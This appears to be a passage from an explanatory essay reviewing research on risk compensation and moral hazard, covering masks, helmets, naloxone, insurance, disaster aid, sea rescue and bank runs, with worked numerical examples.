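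The evidence on movement outside the home leans towards compensation. Five of ten natural experiments found that people went out more when the authorities required masks, four found no change and one found that they went out less. However, mask rules often took effect alongside other changes, and going out more is not reckless if it has become safer.

A large experiment in Paris, published after the review's searches, did find an effect in the street. In *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023), experimenters with and without masks approached pedestrians at traffic lights, stopped one metre away and asked for directions, while a colleague noted how close the pedestrian came. Over more than 4,500 encounters, people came between 1 and 4 centimetres closer when the experimenter wore a mask. The effect was much larger in virtual reality, where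 64 volunteers stood 12 to 18% closer to masked characters. Volunteers who thought the mask made no difference to the danger did not move closer, which is good evidence that feeling safer caused the effect.

Aranguren and colleagues then asked whether standing closer could cancel the mask's benefit. They used a model in which the chance of infection falls with distance, and chose assumptions that made cancellation more likely. They assumed that the mask only halved the risk, that people already stood much closer than average, and that people stood 15 centimetres closer because of it. The masked encounter was still safer in every group they considered. They acknowledge that the exact shape of the curve relating risk to distance is a guess, but it would have to be very wrong for a few centimetres to cancel the mask's benefit.

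Vaccination is harder to study because cautious people are quicker to get vaccinated. Chen, Nakanishi and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the causal effects of COVID-19 vaccination*, avoided this problem by using a Japanese rule that gave priority to people born before April 1957. People born in March and April 1957 are alike in almost every way, but in July 2021 those born in March were 47 percentage points more likely to have had two doses. Any jump in behaviour at that birth-date cutoff is therefore probably due to the vaccine. This method is called a regression-discontinuity design.

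None of the 14 behaviours changed significantly. The estimated effect on mask-wearing was zero, give or take about seven percentage points, but around 98% of people of that age wore masks anyway, and social pressure may have kept them doing so regardless of how they saw their own risk. Staying at home was more a matter of choice. It rose by an estimated six points, but the interval ran from a fall of 13 to a rise of 26. The survey also took place no more than about three months after vaccination of this age group began. Chen and colleagues mention research from England and Wales in which people did more non-essential shopping and met more people from other households after vaccination, so the Japanese result may not apply elsewhere.

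### Bicycle helmets

People who ask for PrEP tend to take more risks than average, while people who wear bicycle helmets tend to take fewer. Simply comparing users with non-users therefore makes PrEP look as if it causes recklessness and helmets look as if they prevent it. This problem affects the evidence in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019), a review of 23 studies. Eighteen did not support risk compensation, three had mixed results and two supported it. In ten, helmet wearers behaved more safely, but most of those studies looked at things like drinking or traffic offences and could not show that wearing a helmet had changed behaviour.

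Only three of the 23 studies observed the same cyclists with and without a helmet, all in Norway. In two of them, people who usually wore helmets rode more slowly without one, while people who didn't usually wear helmets rode no faster when they put one on. Esmaeilikia and colleagues count this against risk compensation, arguing that the theory concerns what happens when people put a helmet on. That seems too strict. If regular wearers slow down without a helmet, they were riding faster because they had one. They may have learned over time what speed feels right with a helmet, though the third study offers little support for this explanation. Its riders were not regular wearers, and they did not slow down when they took the helmet off, even after they had had time to get used to it.

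The two supportive studies came from one British laboratory. In the first, Walker cycled with and without a helmet and found that drivers passed him closer when he wore it. That would mean drivers were responding to someone else's protection, but a reanalysis found no difference in how often they came within a metre. In the second, published in 2016, Gamble and Walker had people inflate a balloon on a computer screen, a standard test in which each pump adds to the winnings until the balloon bursts. People wearing a bicycle helmet took more risks than people wearing a baseball cap.

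A helmet can't protect anyone from a balloon bursting on a screen, so Peltzman's calculating driver would have ignored it. If the result is right, feeling safe in one way can make people bolder about something unrelated, and a guardian that prevented only catastrophes might also affect everyday choices. But this is one laboratory finding from a game, and the studies of real cyclists give little reason to expect a large effect on the road.

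### When people act on feeling safe, and the case of naloxone

In these studies, the clearest difference between people who took more risks and those who did not was whether they believed their protection was strong. The volunteers in virtual reality moved closer only if the mask changed their estimate of the danger, and the women in Dakar kept using condoms when they doubted PrEP. People are also more likely to take risks when they can see the protection, as Hedlund's conditions for drivers would suggest, since a mask, unlike a vaccine, is visible when they choose where to stand. A reward for taking risks probably matters too, but no study here combined a strong reward with strong confidence in the protection.

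Naloxone comes closer to that combination. It reverses an overdose of heroin or another opioid within minutes, so a drug user with naloxone in the house has something like a rescuer on call. The reward for taking more is immediate, and users can see naloxone work on their friends. The likeness is limited because somebody else usually has to give it, and it can bring on a miserable withdrawal.

During the 2000s and 2010s, US states passed laws that made naloxone easier to get. Doleac and Mukherjee (2018), in *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, compared states before and after these changes. They estimated that wider access increased opioid-related emergency department visits and opioid-related theft without reducing deaths overall, and that it raised deaths in the Midwest by 14%. Rees and colleagues (2017), in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, also used the timing of state laws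 but estimated that the laws reduced opioid deaths by 9 to 11%, and found no increase in recreational use of prescription painkillers.

The disagreement is hard to settle because states passed the laws while their overdose problems were getting worse, and because fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, was spreading at different speeds in different places. A law can also change little if pharmacies don't stock naloxone, and in that case flat death rates don't show how users respond to having it.

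The extra emergency visits and thefts could have occurred without anyone becoming reckless, because people whom naloxone saves may go to hospital and may keep using drugs and stealing to pay for them. Doleac and Mukherjee recognise this explanation, but state totals cannot easily separate it from moral hazard. Separating the two would require records of how much the same people used, and whether they used alone, before and after they had access to naloxone.

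## Why insurance weakens care, and when it does not

Unlike seat belts, PrEP and naloxone, a theft or car insurance policy doesn't change the danger itself. It only pays money after the event. If people have more accidents because they have insurance, they must have become less careful. (Health insurance is different, since it pays for treatment that can prevent further illness.)

Most studies of insurance compare people whose insurer bears a larger share of any loss with people whose insurer bears less. People usually know what coverage they have, so these studies use people with little or no coverage in place of people who are protected without knowing it. The main problem is that people who expect trouble tend to buy more insurance, which can make insurance appear to cause accidents. The best studies therefore assign coverage at random.

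### The hidden-action model

Suppose a householder has a €100 carpet under an old pipe. If she ignores the pipe, it has a 20% chance of bursting this year and ruining the carpet. Checking it regularly lowers the chance to 10% and costs her €4 worth of time. Without insurance, she checks, because doing so cuts her average loss by €10, from €20 to €10.

Now suppose an insurer covers a share *a* of the loss. Checking saves her only €10 × (1 − *a*), because the insurer gets the rest of the benefit. With 50% coverage she saves €5 and still checks. With 60% she saves exactly the €4 that the checks cost, and with any more than that she stops. (This counts only averages, and someone who dislikes risk may stop at a slightly different point.)

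The table assumes that the insurer correctly predicts whether she will check, and charges a premium equal to its average payout.

| Insurance | Does she check? | Premium | Average loss she bears | Cost of checking | Average yearly total | Her loss if the pipe bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | €0 | €10 | €4 | €14 | €100 |
| 60% coverage | Yes, just | €6 | €4 | €4 | €14 | €40 |
| Full coverage, checks unseen | No | €20 | €0 | €0 | €20 | €0 |
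| Full coverage, but only if she checked | Yes | €10 | €0 | €4 | €14 | €0 |

With full coverage and an insurer that can't see whether she checks, she pays €20 a year for a problem she could manage for €14. In the bottom row, she bears no risk and pays no more on average than she would without insurance. She keeps checking because skipping would save her €4 but leave her with an average loss of €20 that the insurer wouldn't cover.

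So full coverage and full care can coexist. Insurance weakens care only if somebody else bears part of the loss and also cannot see what the insured person does. (A guardian that saw and prevented nearly everything would strain the model, since care would have little left to prevent.)

### How economists developed the idea

Kenneth Arrow began the modern discussion in 1963 by asking why markets did not offer complete insurance against medical costs. Mark Pauly replied in 1968 that complete insurance might not be worth having, because people use more medical care when someone else pays. Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, a short history from a health economics institute, quotes Pauly's view that this response is "a result not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior". Everyone who buys the insurance shares the cost of one patient's extra treatment, so no single patient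 has a reason to hold back. Arrow accepted the point in the same journal issue as Pauly's reply.

Pauly's comment, reprinted as *The economics of moral hazard* (2010), describes the result as a prisoners' dilemma, in which everyone would gain if all held back, but each person does better by not holding back. A householder with full coverage is in the same position when her insurer can't see whether she makes checks. If she alone started checking, she would spend €4 and still pay a €20 premium, because the insurer couldn't tell her from its other customers.

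In 1972 Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished "self-protection", which makes a loss less likely, from "self-insurance", which makes it smaller. Checking the pipes is self-protection, and rolling up the carpet before a holiday is self-insurance. According to Healthcare Economist's summary, they concluded that insurance usually discourages self-protection if the insurer can't observe it. If the insurer can observe it, people have a reason to do more of it because it lowers their premiums.

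Shavell's *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (1979) analysed both care that the insurer observes and care that it doesn't. Holmstrom's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) proved more generally that when two parties share a risk and one of them acts in private, any extra information about what that person did, however imperfect, allows a contract that leaves both better off. If the parties can observe everything, the contract can penalise carelessness directly and share the risk ideally. Otherwise, rewards and penalties should depend on how strongly the outcome suggests that the person slacked.

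In Holmstrom's numerical example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs before it breaks down. If the owner can watch him work, the owner pays a flat wage and insists on full effort. If the owner sees only how long the machine runs, the repairman's pay has to depend on that, which exposes him to bad luck. Even under the best such contract, he makes half the effort, and the machine runs half as long on average.

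### Deductibles and dearer renewals

The usual remedy is to leave part of the risk with the insured person. Under a deductible, the insured person pays the first part of any loss, say €40, and the insurer pays the rest. Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, explain that a deductible is the best arrangement when care affects only the chance of an accident, because the aim is then to discourage having an accident at all.

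If care affects only the size of the loss, the best contract is almost the reverse. The insurer covers small losses in full and only part of large ones. A householder who can't stop a pipe from bursting but can turn off the water quickly should pay part of the bill if a puddle becomes a flood.

Insurers also raise premiums for customers who make claims, a practice called experience rating. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2019) studies a large US car insurer where a claim raised the renewal premium by 10 to 50%. The average driver paid $380 for six months of liability insurance, which covers harm to others, so a claim would have added between $38 and $190 to a bill of that size.

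According to Parra and Winter, experience rating encourages care because insurers don't know which drivers are naturally safe. A driver who avoids accidents looks naturally safe and gets a lower premium later, which makes effort worthwhile now. If drivers differed only in how hard they tried, insurers couldn't use an accident this year to predict next year's risk, and competition would keep them from charging more for it.

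Both remedies share a drawback, because they encourage care by making accidents expensive for the insured person, who bought the policy to avoid that expense.

### Monitored car insurance

Monitoring lets insurers see how much care their customers take. In a study by Jin and Vasserman, new customers of a car insurer could plug a monitoring device into their cars for up to six months in return for a possible discount. The data covered more than a million drivers, including many who declined. Those who accepted made about 30% fewer claims while the device was recording than they did afterwards.

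The comparison of the same drivers with and without monitoring is good evidence that they could drive more safely when they had a reason to. It doesn't show how careless insurance had made them, because the discount was a new reward for good driving and may have made them more careful than they would have been with no insurance at all. Safer drivers were also more likely to volunteer for monitoring, which explains about a third of the difference in risk between monitored and unmonitored drivers. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver would give up $93 to avoid being monitored.

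In *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving*, Ebert, McDonald and colleagues (2025) assigned 1,449 US drivers to groups at random, so drivers did not choose their own group. A phone app recorded how all of them drove. Three groups also got weekly feedback and could earn up to $100 for driving safely over 12 weeks, while a control group got neither. Compared with the control group, drivers in those three groups cut speeding by 11 to 13%, hard braking by 16 to 21% and rapid acceleration by 16 to 25%.

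Because the app recorded the control group too, these figures show the effect of feedback and money on top of monitoring. The improvement lasted for the six weeks after the rewards ended, but the app was still running, so the trial can't show how people would have driven once the recording stopped.

Handheld phone use didn't change, which Ebert blames on the app's lenient grading. In Penn Medicine's *Safe driving habits boosted by insurance plans* (2026), he says the app in effect gave an A for phone use to the average driver, who was handling a phone 6% of the time.

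The strongest evidence that drivers may ignore their insurance altogether also comes from phone use. *Re-examining Moral Hazard under Inattention* (Jin, 2023) used sensor data from the phones of drivers for a ride-hailing company. Handling a phone made accidents more likely, but drivers cut back very little in the rain, when it was more dangerous. They also didn't detectably cut back when changes in state rules reduced part of their insurance. The company then sent some of the heaviest phone users a single text message that pointed out the habit and said they could be suspended if passengers complained. Their phone use fell by a third on the first day and was still 15% lower a month later.

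Jin concludes that inattention severely limits moral hazard, since people who aren't thinking about a risk can't weigh it against their coverage. That fits Hedlund's condition that drivers must notice a safety measure before they respond to it. But the test of insurance was mild, because the coverage that shrank was for drivers' own medical bills and for accidents in which the other party failed to pay, while their liability coverage stayed close to unlimited. Some drivers may not have known about the change, in which case their behaviour is weak evidence of how people react to protection they know about.

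Jin also warns that claims are a poor measure of accidents, because people don't report every accident to their insurer. If monitored drivers kept quiet about small collisions to protect their discount, they may have become less than 30% safer. Jin and Vasserman tried to limit this problem by using only liability claims, which involve another party and are harder to hide, but Jin questions in a later paper whether that is enough.

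### More treatment after people fall ill

Economists call taking less care before a loss "ex ante" moral hazard, and using more services after the loss "ex post" moral hazard. A person with good health insurance might take more risk by smoking more because treatment is cheap, or might take no more risk than before but see the doctor more often.

Researchers have tested unusually well how insurance affects the amount of medical care people use. From 1974 to 1981, the RAND Health Insurance Experiment randomly assigned about 2,000 American households to insurance plans that charged them between 0% and 95% of their medical bills. *The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, Three Decades Later* (Aron-Dine, Einav and Finkelstein, 2013) reports that the plans capped each family's yearly payments at $1,000 or less (about $4,000 in 2011 dollars).

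People with free care used more of it. *Co-insurance and health care utilization in Japanese patients with rheumatoid arthritis* reports that spending averaged $2,170 with free care. It was $648 (30%) lower for those who paid 25% of the bill and $845 (39%) lower for those who paid 95%. Raising the charge from 25% to 95% made little further difference, presumably partly because families paying 95% reached the cap sooner and then paid nothing.

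Economists often summarise the experiment by saying that a 10% rise in the price to patients cuts medical spending by about 2%. Aron-Dine and colleagues caution against relying on one such number because, with a yearly cap, the price of a doctor's visit depends on how much the family has already spent that year and how much more it expects to spend.

In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for the chance to apply for Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues (2012), in *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, found that winners were about 25 percentage points more likely than losers to have insurance in the following year. *Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), reports that researchers used this difference to estimate the effects of the insurance itself.

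| Outcome | Average without Medicaid | Effect of Medicaid |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to a doctor's office in a year | 5.5 | +2.7 |
| Emergency department visits in about 18 months | 1.02 | +0.41 |
| Share of people with depression | 30% | −9.2 percentage points |

Hospital admissions rose by 30% under Medicaid. If anything, new patients went to both doctors and emergency departments more often, although many people had expected doctor visits to replace emergency visits. The extra emergency visits continued throughout the two years of data. Medicaid also nearly eliminated catastrophic medical bills. Finkelstein estimated that it raised annual medical spending by about 25%, according to Econlib.

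### Health habits

There is much less evidence on whether health insurance makes people look after themselves less well, because studies seldom measure diet, smoking or exercise directly. Researchers in Oregon measured blood pressure, cholesterol, blood sugar and an overall score for heart risk, and found no significant change in any of them in the first two years. They could rule out an average rise of more than about 2 millimetres of mercury in systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading.

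Those results count against a large, rapid decline in healthy habits, but a smaller one could have gone undetected. Some people may have eaten worse while taking more medication, and the harm from smoking or a poor diet can take decades to appear. Screening, one kind of care before illness, clearly increased. People with Medicaid reported 50% more cholesterol checks and twice as many mammograms.

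Insurance is also likely to cause less carelessness about health than about household goods such as carpets, because health insurance pays for treatment but not for the pain, lost time and fear that come with being ill. In terms of the householder example, a policy that covers every medical bill may still cover well under 60% of the patient's total loss from illness.

### When extra use is a benefit

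The RAND experiment seems to suggest that much of the extra treatment was wasteful, since people who paid more of their own bills used less care but were no less healthy on average. Results like these encouraged some economists to favour high charges for patients. *Distinguishing moral hazard from access for high-cost healthcare under insurance* describes one proposal that people pay half of every bill, with no upper limit.

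*The effects of patient cost-sharing on health expenditure and health* notes that, contrary to the average result, charges did affect the health of people in the RAND experiment who were both poor and chronically ill. Charges are also a clumsy way to prevent waste. A recent review, *Navigating adverse selection and moral hazard in health insurance*, reports that deductibles reduce both needed and unneeded care.

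The economist John Nyman challenges the assumption that extra use is a cost of insurance. His work "turns the conventional view of moral hazard on its head", according to The Incidental Economist's *Moral hazard*. Suppose a woman with €20,000 in savings needs a €50,000 operation and can have it only if she is insured. The standard analysis counts the operation as extra use caused by a low price. Nyman would say that the insurance moved money to her from people who stayed well, when she needed it most, and that she bought the policy so that she could get the operation.

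To apply the argument, we can imagine that the insurer gives her €50,000 in cash when she falls ill, to spend as she likes. If she still chooses the operation, the extra use is worth its cost to her. If she would rather keep the money, as she might with a €400 scan that would give her doctor no new information, the extra use is waste. In *The Risk Protection Value of Moral Hazard*, Acquatella and Marone (2025) use a standard economic model to reach a related conclusion, that people's freedom to change what they do when insured can be central to how well insurance protects them.

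Nobody has offered the Oregon patients that choice, so either kind could account for much of the 25% rise in spending. But people poor enough for Medicaid have little to spend on treatment, and some of them were probably getting care they had wanted for years. Someone who finally sees a doctor about an old complaint is using more help because it is available, but is no more reckless or passive than before.

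## Rescuers who cannot refuse to help

An insurer can threaten to refuse claims from customers who didn't check their pipes, and customers will believe it because refusing a claim saves the insurer money. Protectors who care about the people they protect have more trouble making such a threat believable. A mountain rescue team may warn walkers that it won't come out for people in sandals, but it will go if someone in sandals is stuck on a ledge, and walkers who know this can ignore the warning.

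### The Samaritan's dilemma

The economist James Buchanan named this problem in a 1975 essay, *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, reprinted in 2025. In a simple game that illustrates it, a ward knows that a flood is coming. Preparing costs her 3 and prevents all the damage. If she doesn't prepare, she will lose 10 unless a protector rescues her, which costs the protector 4 and prevents the whole loss. The protector counts her losses as its own.

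| What happens | Cost to the ward | Cost of rescue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She prepares | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| She doesn't prepare, and the protector rescues her | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| She doesn't prepare, and the protector refuses | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Solving the game starts with the last decision, which is the protector's. If the ward has not prepared, the protector can spend 4 to rescue her or lose 10, and so rescues her. She foresees this, so she can pay 3 to prepare or pay nothing, and she doesn't prepare. The total cost is 4, when preparing would have cost 3.

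The protector could announce in advance that it will not rescue anyone who failed to prepare. If the ward believed this, she would prepare, because she would lose 3 by preparing and 10 in a flood without rescue. But she has no reason to believe it, because the protector is benevolent and, once the flood arrives, refusing would leave it 6 worse off than rescuing her. A less benevolent protector, one that gave her losses only 30% of the weight of its own, would do better. It would count a loss of 4 from rescuing her and 3 from refusing, so it would leave her to the flood. Knowing that, she would prepare and not need rescuing.

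This is the best theoretical argument for a hidden protector. A ward who doesn't know about the protector compares the 3 she would spend on preparing with the 10 she could lose, and prepares. But hiding the protector saves money only if rescue costs more than preparation, which may not be true of a very powerful protector. If a rescue cost only 1, the ward would still spend 3 on preparing because she didn't know she could be rescued.

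### Time inconsistency

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, described a more general problem that economists call time inconsistency. A protector wants to announce one policy in advance but will prefer another when harm arrives. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain. People would stay away if they were sure it would never build levees there, but they know that once enough houses are standing, the government will want to protect them. So they build the houses, and army engineers then build the levees.

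Patents involve the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone may copy it, but if a government always allowed copying, there would soon be few new inventions. Governments mostly avoid this mistake because the effect on inventors is obvious.

The policymaker in these examples need not be selfish, ignorant or short-sighted. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that people have always had reason to complain about greedy rulers, but that it was surprising to find a problem even in a society of identical households. The problem arises because a policymaker who does what is best at each moment takes people's earlier decisions as given, even though those decisions depended on what people expected the policymaker to do.

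In Kydland and Prescott's mathematics, being unable to refuse help does no harm if the policy people expect doesn't affect their earlier decisions. A perfectly hidden guardian would meet that condition, since nobody can plan around a rescue they don't expect. But the problem arises even when people have only some idea of how the policymaker tends to respond, and wards who had seen a long run of lucky escapes might have that.

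### Making the ward prepare

If floods come every year, the protector might refuse one rescue to teach the ward to prepare. Refusing loses 6 more than rescuing, and each later year in which she prepares gains back 1, so making up the loss takes six such years. The lesson also fails if both of them know which flood will be the last. The protector will rescue her from that one whatever happened before, so she won't prepare for it. Refusing the year before would therefore teach her nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier flood.

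Refusing to help is more likely to encourage precautions if people are unsure how soft-hearted their protector is, or if others are watching. Abandoning one village could prevent more harm than it caused within a year if it led ten others to prepare. ProMarket, an economics site, says that Buchanan's essay is partly about this kind of "strategic courage". A protector that everyone knew to be benevolent would find it hard to make people doubt that it would help, and a refusal can't teach anyone to prepare if the first disaster leaves no survivors.

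A law can forbid the protector to help. *Rules vs. Discretion*, an explainer from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives the example of a rule of "no flood relief, period". But the legislature can repeal the rule once people are stranded by a flood, so legislators would face the same difficulty in refusing help.

Making the ward prepare is more promising, because the total cost falls to 3 and the protector never has to refuse to help anyone. Kydland and Prescott's flood plain would stay empty if the law banned building there. But the protector must be able to check that wards comply, and the wards lose the freedom to decide for themselves.

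The protector could also rescue the ward and send her a bill. If the bill is 4 and preparing costs 3, she prepares. This threat is easier to believe than a threat to refuse rescue, because nobody drowns when the protector carries it out. She may still doubt it somewhat, since a kind protector may not want to collect money from someone who has just been through a flood.

### Disaster aid and flood insurance

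US disaster policy provides examples of two of these remedies. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gives grants to households after a disaster but requires some recipients in high-risk areas to then buy flood insurance, a form of compulsory preparation. The government also offers low-interest loans, which are closer to charging for rescue because recipients must repay them.

In *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?*, Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2018) compared aid payments with insurance purchases from 2000 to 2011. In the year after households received grants, average cover fell by $4,000 to $5,000, or roughly 3%. The number of insured households did not fall, probably because of the requirement to insure. Loans had no systematic effect, as one would expect if people who must repay the aid still have a reason to insure.

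The average flood grant was only $2,984, so people gave up more insurance cover than they had received in aid. This was not necessarily foolish, because cover is the most an insurer would pay after a flood, and many policyholders will never claim it.

*Does Federal Disaster Assistance Crowd Out Private Demand for Insurance?* (2013), an earlier Florida study by the same economists, found that people bought less insurance afterwards where grants were largest and more where they were smallest. Kousky and colleagues suggest that people learn from a small grant not to rely on the government, which would mean that a disappointing rescue can make people more careful.

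Studies of other kinds of aid disagree. Davlasheridze and Miao (2019) found that federal grants for public clean-up and rebuilding reduced the share of households with flood insurance. Those grants go to local governments, so they give households no duty to insure. But *Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US* reports 5.2% more policies in the year after a county received federal payouts. The duty to insure could explain some of that increase, and so could the flood itself, which frightens people with or without aid.

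*Solving Congress's Samaritan's Dilemma*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites research by Raschky and Schwindt on 5,089 natural disasters in 81 developing countries. The research found that past foreign aid weakened the incentive to take protective measures.

The American studies compare places that had received different amounts of aid under the same national policy, rather than comparing known aid with hidden aid. They therefore show how people react when they learn from experience what their protector does. Households that got grants reacted only slightly. The reaction was also closer to passivity than to recklessness, since people who cut their insurance cover had prepared less well for a flood but had not made one more likely.

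### Firefighting and levees

Firefighters can often save a house, whereas a flood grant arrives after the damage. In the western United States, federal and state agencies do much of the firefighting at no charge to the homeowner. Baylis and Boomhower (2019), in *Moral Hazard, Wildfires, and the Economic Incidence of Natural Disasters*, estimated the cost of protecting homes by comparing fires that started at different distances from homes in the same national forest. Their figures imply that a fire starting within 5 kilometres of a home would cost about 90% less to fight with no homes within 40 kilometres.

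The expected future cost of fighting fires to protect a home is under $500 for half of the homes near wild vegetation. *The Economic Incidence of Wildfire Suppression in the United States* (2023), the published version of the study, also reports that this cost can exceed 20% of a home's value in the most dangerous areas. It averages 36% of home value for about 11,000 homes in the most fire-prone and sparsely populated places.

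Baylis and Boomhower then estimated how many homes people would have built if they had to pay for this protection. In what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, they assumed that a 1% rise in price reduces the number of homes by 1%, and found that free firefighting had added about 84,000 homes in risky areas, or 2.3%, and up to 27% in the costliest places. They could not observe the response directly because they knew of no part of the country where firefighters make no effort to save homes, which left them without an unprotected group to study.

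The calculation compares free protection with protection that residents pay for, and in both cases residents know they are protected. It therefore suggests that charging residents would help, but it provides little evidence about whether hiding the protector would. Charging has proved difficult. California introduced an annual fee of about $150 per home in 2014 and suspended it in 2017 because homeowners disliked it. The fee was also the same for everyone, so it gave nobody a reason to build somewhere safer.

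Levees can attract building in a similar way. Suppose ten houses stand on a plain that floods once every ten years on average, and each flood wrecks them all, for an average loss of one house a year. The town then builds a levee that holds back all but a once-a-century flood. If nobody else moves in, the average loss falls to one house every ten years. But the plain is now dry for decades at a time, and people build on it. Once there are 100 houses, the average loss is back to one a year, with all 100 wrecked in a single flood.

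This is called the levee effect, and in the example the extra building cancels all of the levee's benefit. In Kydland and Prescott's flood plain, the houses come before the levees, but each levee can then attract more houses, which need a bigger levee. Their example is an illustration, so it doesn't show how often people build so much that a levee does no good.

The effect would occur even if the levee were hidden, because people can see that the ground stays dry. A guardian that prevented ordinary accidents but could not prevent the worst ones might draw people into danger in the same way, even if nobody knew it existed.

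### Rescue in the Mediterranean

Between 2009 and 2017, roughly 11,500 people died trying to cross the central Mediterranean from North Africa to Europe. In October 2013 Italy began Mare Nostrum, a large rescue operation that patrolled close to Libya. A British minister complained that it encouraged more people to attempt the crossing. A year after it began, the European Union replaced it with a smaller operation, Triton, which at first stayed within about 56 kilometres of the Italian and Maltese coasts. After two shipwrecks killed more than 1,000 people in one week in April 2015, the EU extended Triton's range to 256 kilometres and tripled its budget. Governments had tried to commit themselves to rescuing less, but could not keep to it once people drowned.

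Deiana, Maheshri and Mastrobuoni argue in *Migrants at Sea* (2022) that smugglers took advantage of the rescues. About 11% of migrants crossed on inflatable boats under the limited patrols before Mare Nostrum, and the share was about 61 percentage points higher during the expanded phase of Triton. A place on an inflatable cost perhaps a third or a quarter as much as one on a sturdy wooden boat, and an inflatable didn't need to reach Italy if a rescue ship was waiting near Libya.

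Nobody can count how many people would have crossed without the rescues, so Deiana and colleagues tested for the effect indirectly. High waves are more dangerous to inflatables than to wooden boats. If rescue operations attracted extra passengers on inflatables, the number of crossings should have become more sensitive to wave height, and it did. They concluded that rescue led to more crossings and made each one more dangerous, and in the version published in 2024 they still conclude that this offset the intended safety gain. Even so, they think migrants as a group were probably better off, because many more of them could afford to go.

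The change in boats may have other causes. From 2015 European forces were destroying smugglers' vessels, which made it wasteful to use expensive ones. The type of boat is also a rough measure of danger. The Migration Policy Centre, a European research institute, points out that a new inflatable may be safer than a rusty old wooden boat, and that overcrowding would be a better measure.

Rodríguez Sánchez, Wucherpfennig and colleagues (2023), in *Search-and-rescue in the Central Mediterranean Route does not induce migration*, used data on conflicts, commodity prices, exchange rates, weather and air traffic to predict how many people would have tried to cross each month without the rescue operations. The actual numbers stayed close to the prediction, both during Mare Nostrum and when charities ran many of the rescues. The Migration Policy Centre's *Sea Rescue NGOs* likewise found no relationship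 between charity ships at sea and departures from Libya from 2014 to October 2019.

Both studies can be right about what they measured. Suppose that in one month, the presence of rescue ships led smugglers to send 10,000 people on inflatables instead of wooden boats. Deiana and colleagues would see the change in boats, but Rodríguez Sánchez and colleagues would find that the same number of people crossed. Monthly totals would also not show whether smugglers had moved crossings from calm days to rough ones. Rodríguez Sánchez and colleagues say that rescue may influence smugglers' decisions, even if it has little effect on whether migrants decide to go.

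The studies still disagree about whether rescue leads to more crossings and how it affects their danger. Deiana and colleagues infer extra crossings from a model, while Rodríguez Sánchez and colleagues find no detectable increase, though their method could miss a modest one. In the latter study's data, recorded deaths per crossing were lower during the rescue periods, but many deaths at sea go unrecorded, so this doesn't settle the second question.

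If Deiana and colleagues are right about the boats, it was mainly the smugglers who became more reckless, saving money while their passengers took the risk. The smugglers knew about the protection and reportedly followed the Mare Nostrum ships on a public tracking website. A known guardian might similarly make people who profit from endangering others more reckless, even if most of the people it protects stay as careful as before.

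From 2017, European governments managed to cut back on rescues. Italy pressed charity ships to leave Libyan waters, and the EU helped the Libyan Coast Guard intercept boats and take people back. Hoffmann Pham and Komiyama (2024), in *Strategic choices of migrants and smugglers in the Central Mediterranean sea*, estimate that when the chance of being rescued to Europe falls from 90% to 50%, attempted crossings drop from about 14,600 a month to about 3,400. Rodríguez Sánchez and colleagues also found fewer crossings than predicted after the Libyan interceptions began. But a boat that the coast guard turns back does not reach Europe, even if everyone aboard survives. The fall in crossings therefore shows that people respond to their chances of arriving, but it is much weaker evidence on whether they take more risks when they expect someone to save their lives.

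## Deposit insurance as a cure for panic and a subsidy to risk

Deposit insurance is a promise by a government or an insurance fund to repay a bank's customers, usually up to a limit, if the bank fails. In the United States, the promise comes from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency funded by premiums from banks. A deposit insurer can have a strong reason to publicize its promise, because depositors who know they are covered have no reason to panic. This differs from flood protection, where a rescuer can have a reason to keep quiet because people who expect a rescue may prepare less. But deposit insurance also lets banks gamble at someone else's expense.

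### How a known guarantee stops a run

Banks promise customers their money on demand but lend most of it out for years. If too many customers want their money at once, the bank has to raise cash at a loss, and customers who expect this want to withdraw first. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig modeled this problem in a 1983 paper, reprinted as *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (2000). *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) explains the model with a numerical example.

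A hundred people each deposit $1 in a bank, which invests the money in projects. Every dollar invested returns $2 if the project runs to the end and $1 if the bank stops it early. Twenty-five depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance which ones. People who invested on their own would get $1 if they needed the money early and $2 otherwise. The bank offers $1.28 to those who withdraw early and about $1.81 to those who wait. This pays slightly less on average ($1.68 instead of $1.75), but cautious people prefer it because the worse outcome rises from $1 to $1.28.

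If only those 25 people withdraw, the bank pays them $32 by stopping $32 worth of projects. The other $68 grows to $136, or $1.81 for each of the 75 who waited. If more people withdraw, less remains for the rest.

| People who withdraw early | Left for each person who waits | Better to wait than take $1.28? |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 | Yes |
| 50 | $1.44 | Yes |
| 56 | $1.29 | Yes, just |
| 57 | $1.26 | No |
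| 70 | $0.69 | No |
| 79 or more | Nothing | No |

If all 100 depositors run, the bank can pay only 78 of them. A depositor who doesn't need her money early should therefore wait if she expects few others to withdraw, and run if she expects most of them to. Either expectation comes true if everyone shares it. Diamond points out that a newspaper story can start a run even if many readers know it is wrong, because they may expect other people to act on it. He also thinks it is sensible for a bank to have a large lobby, because passers-by may mistake a queue in the street for a run.

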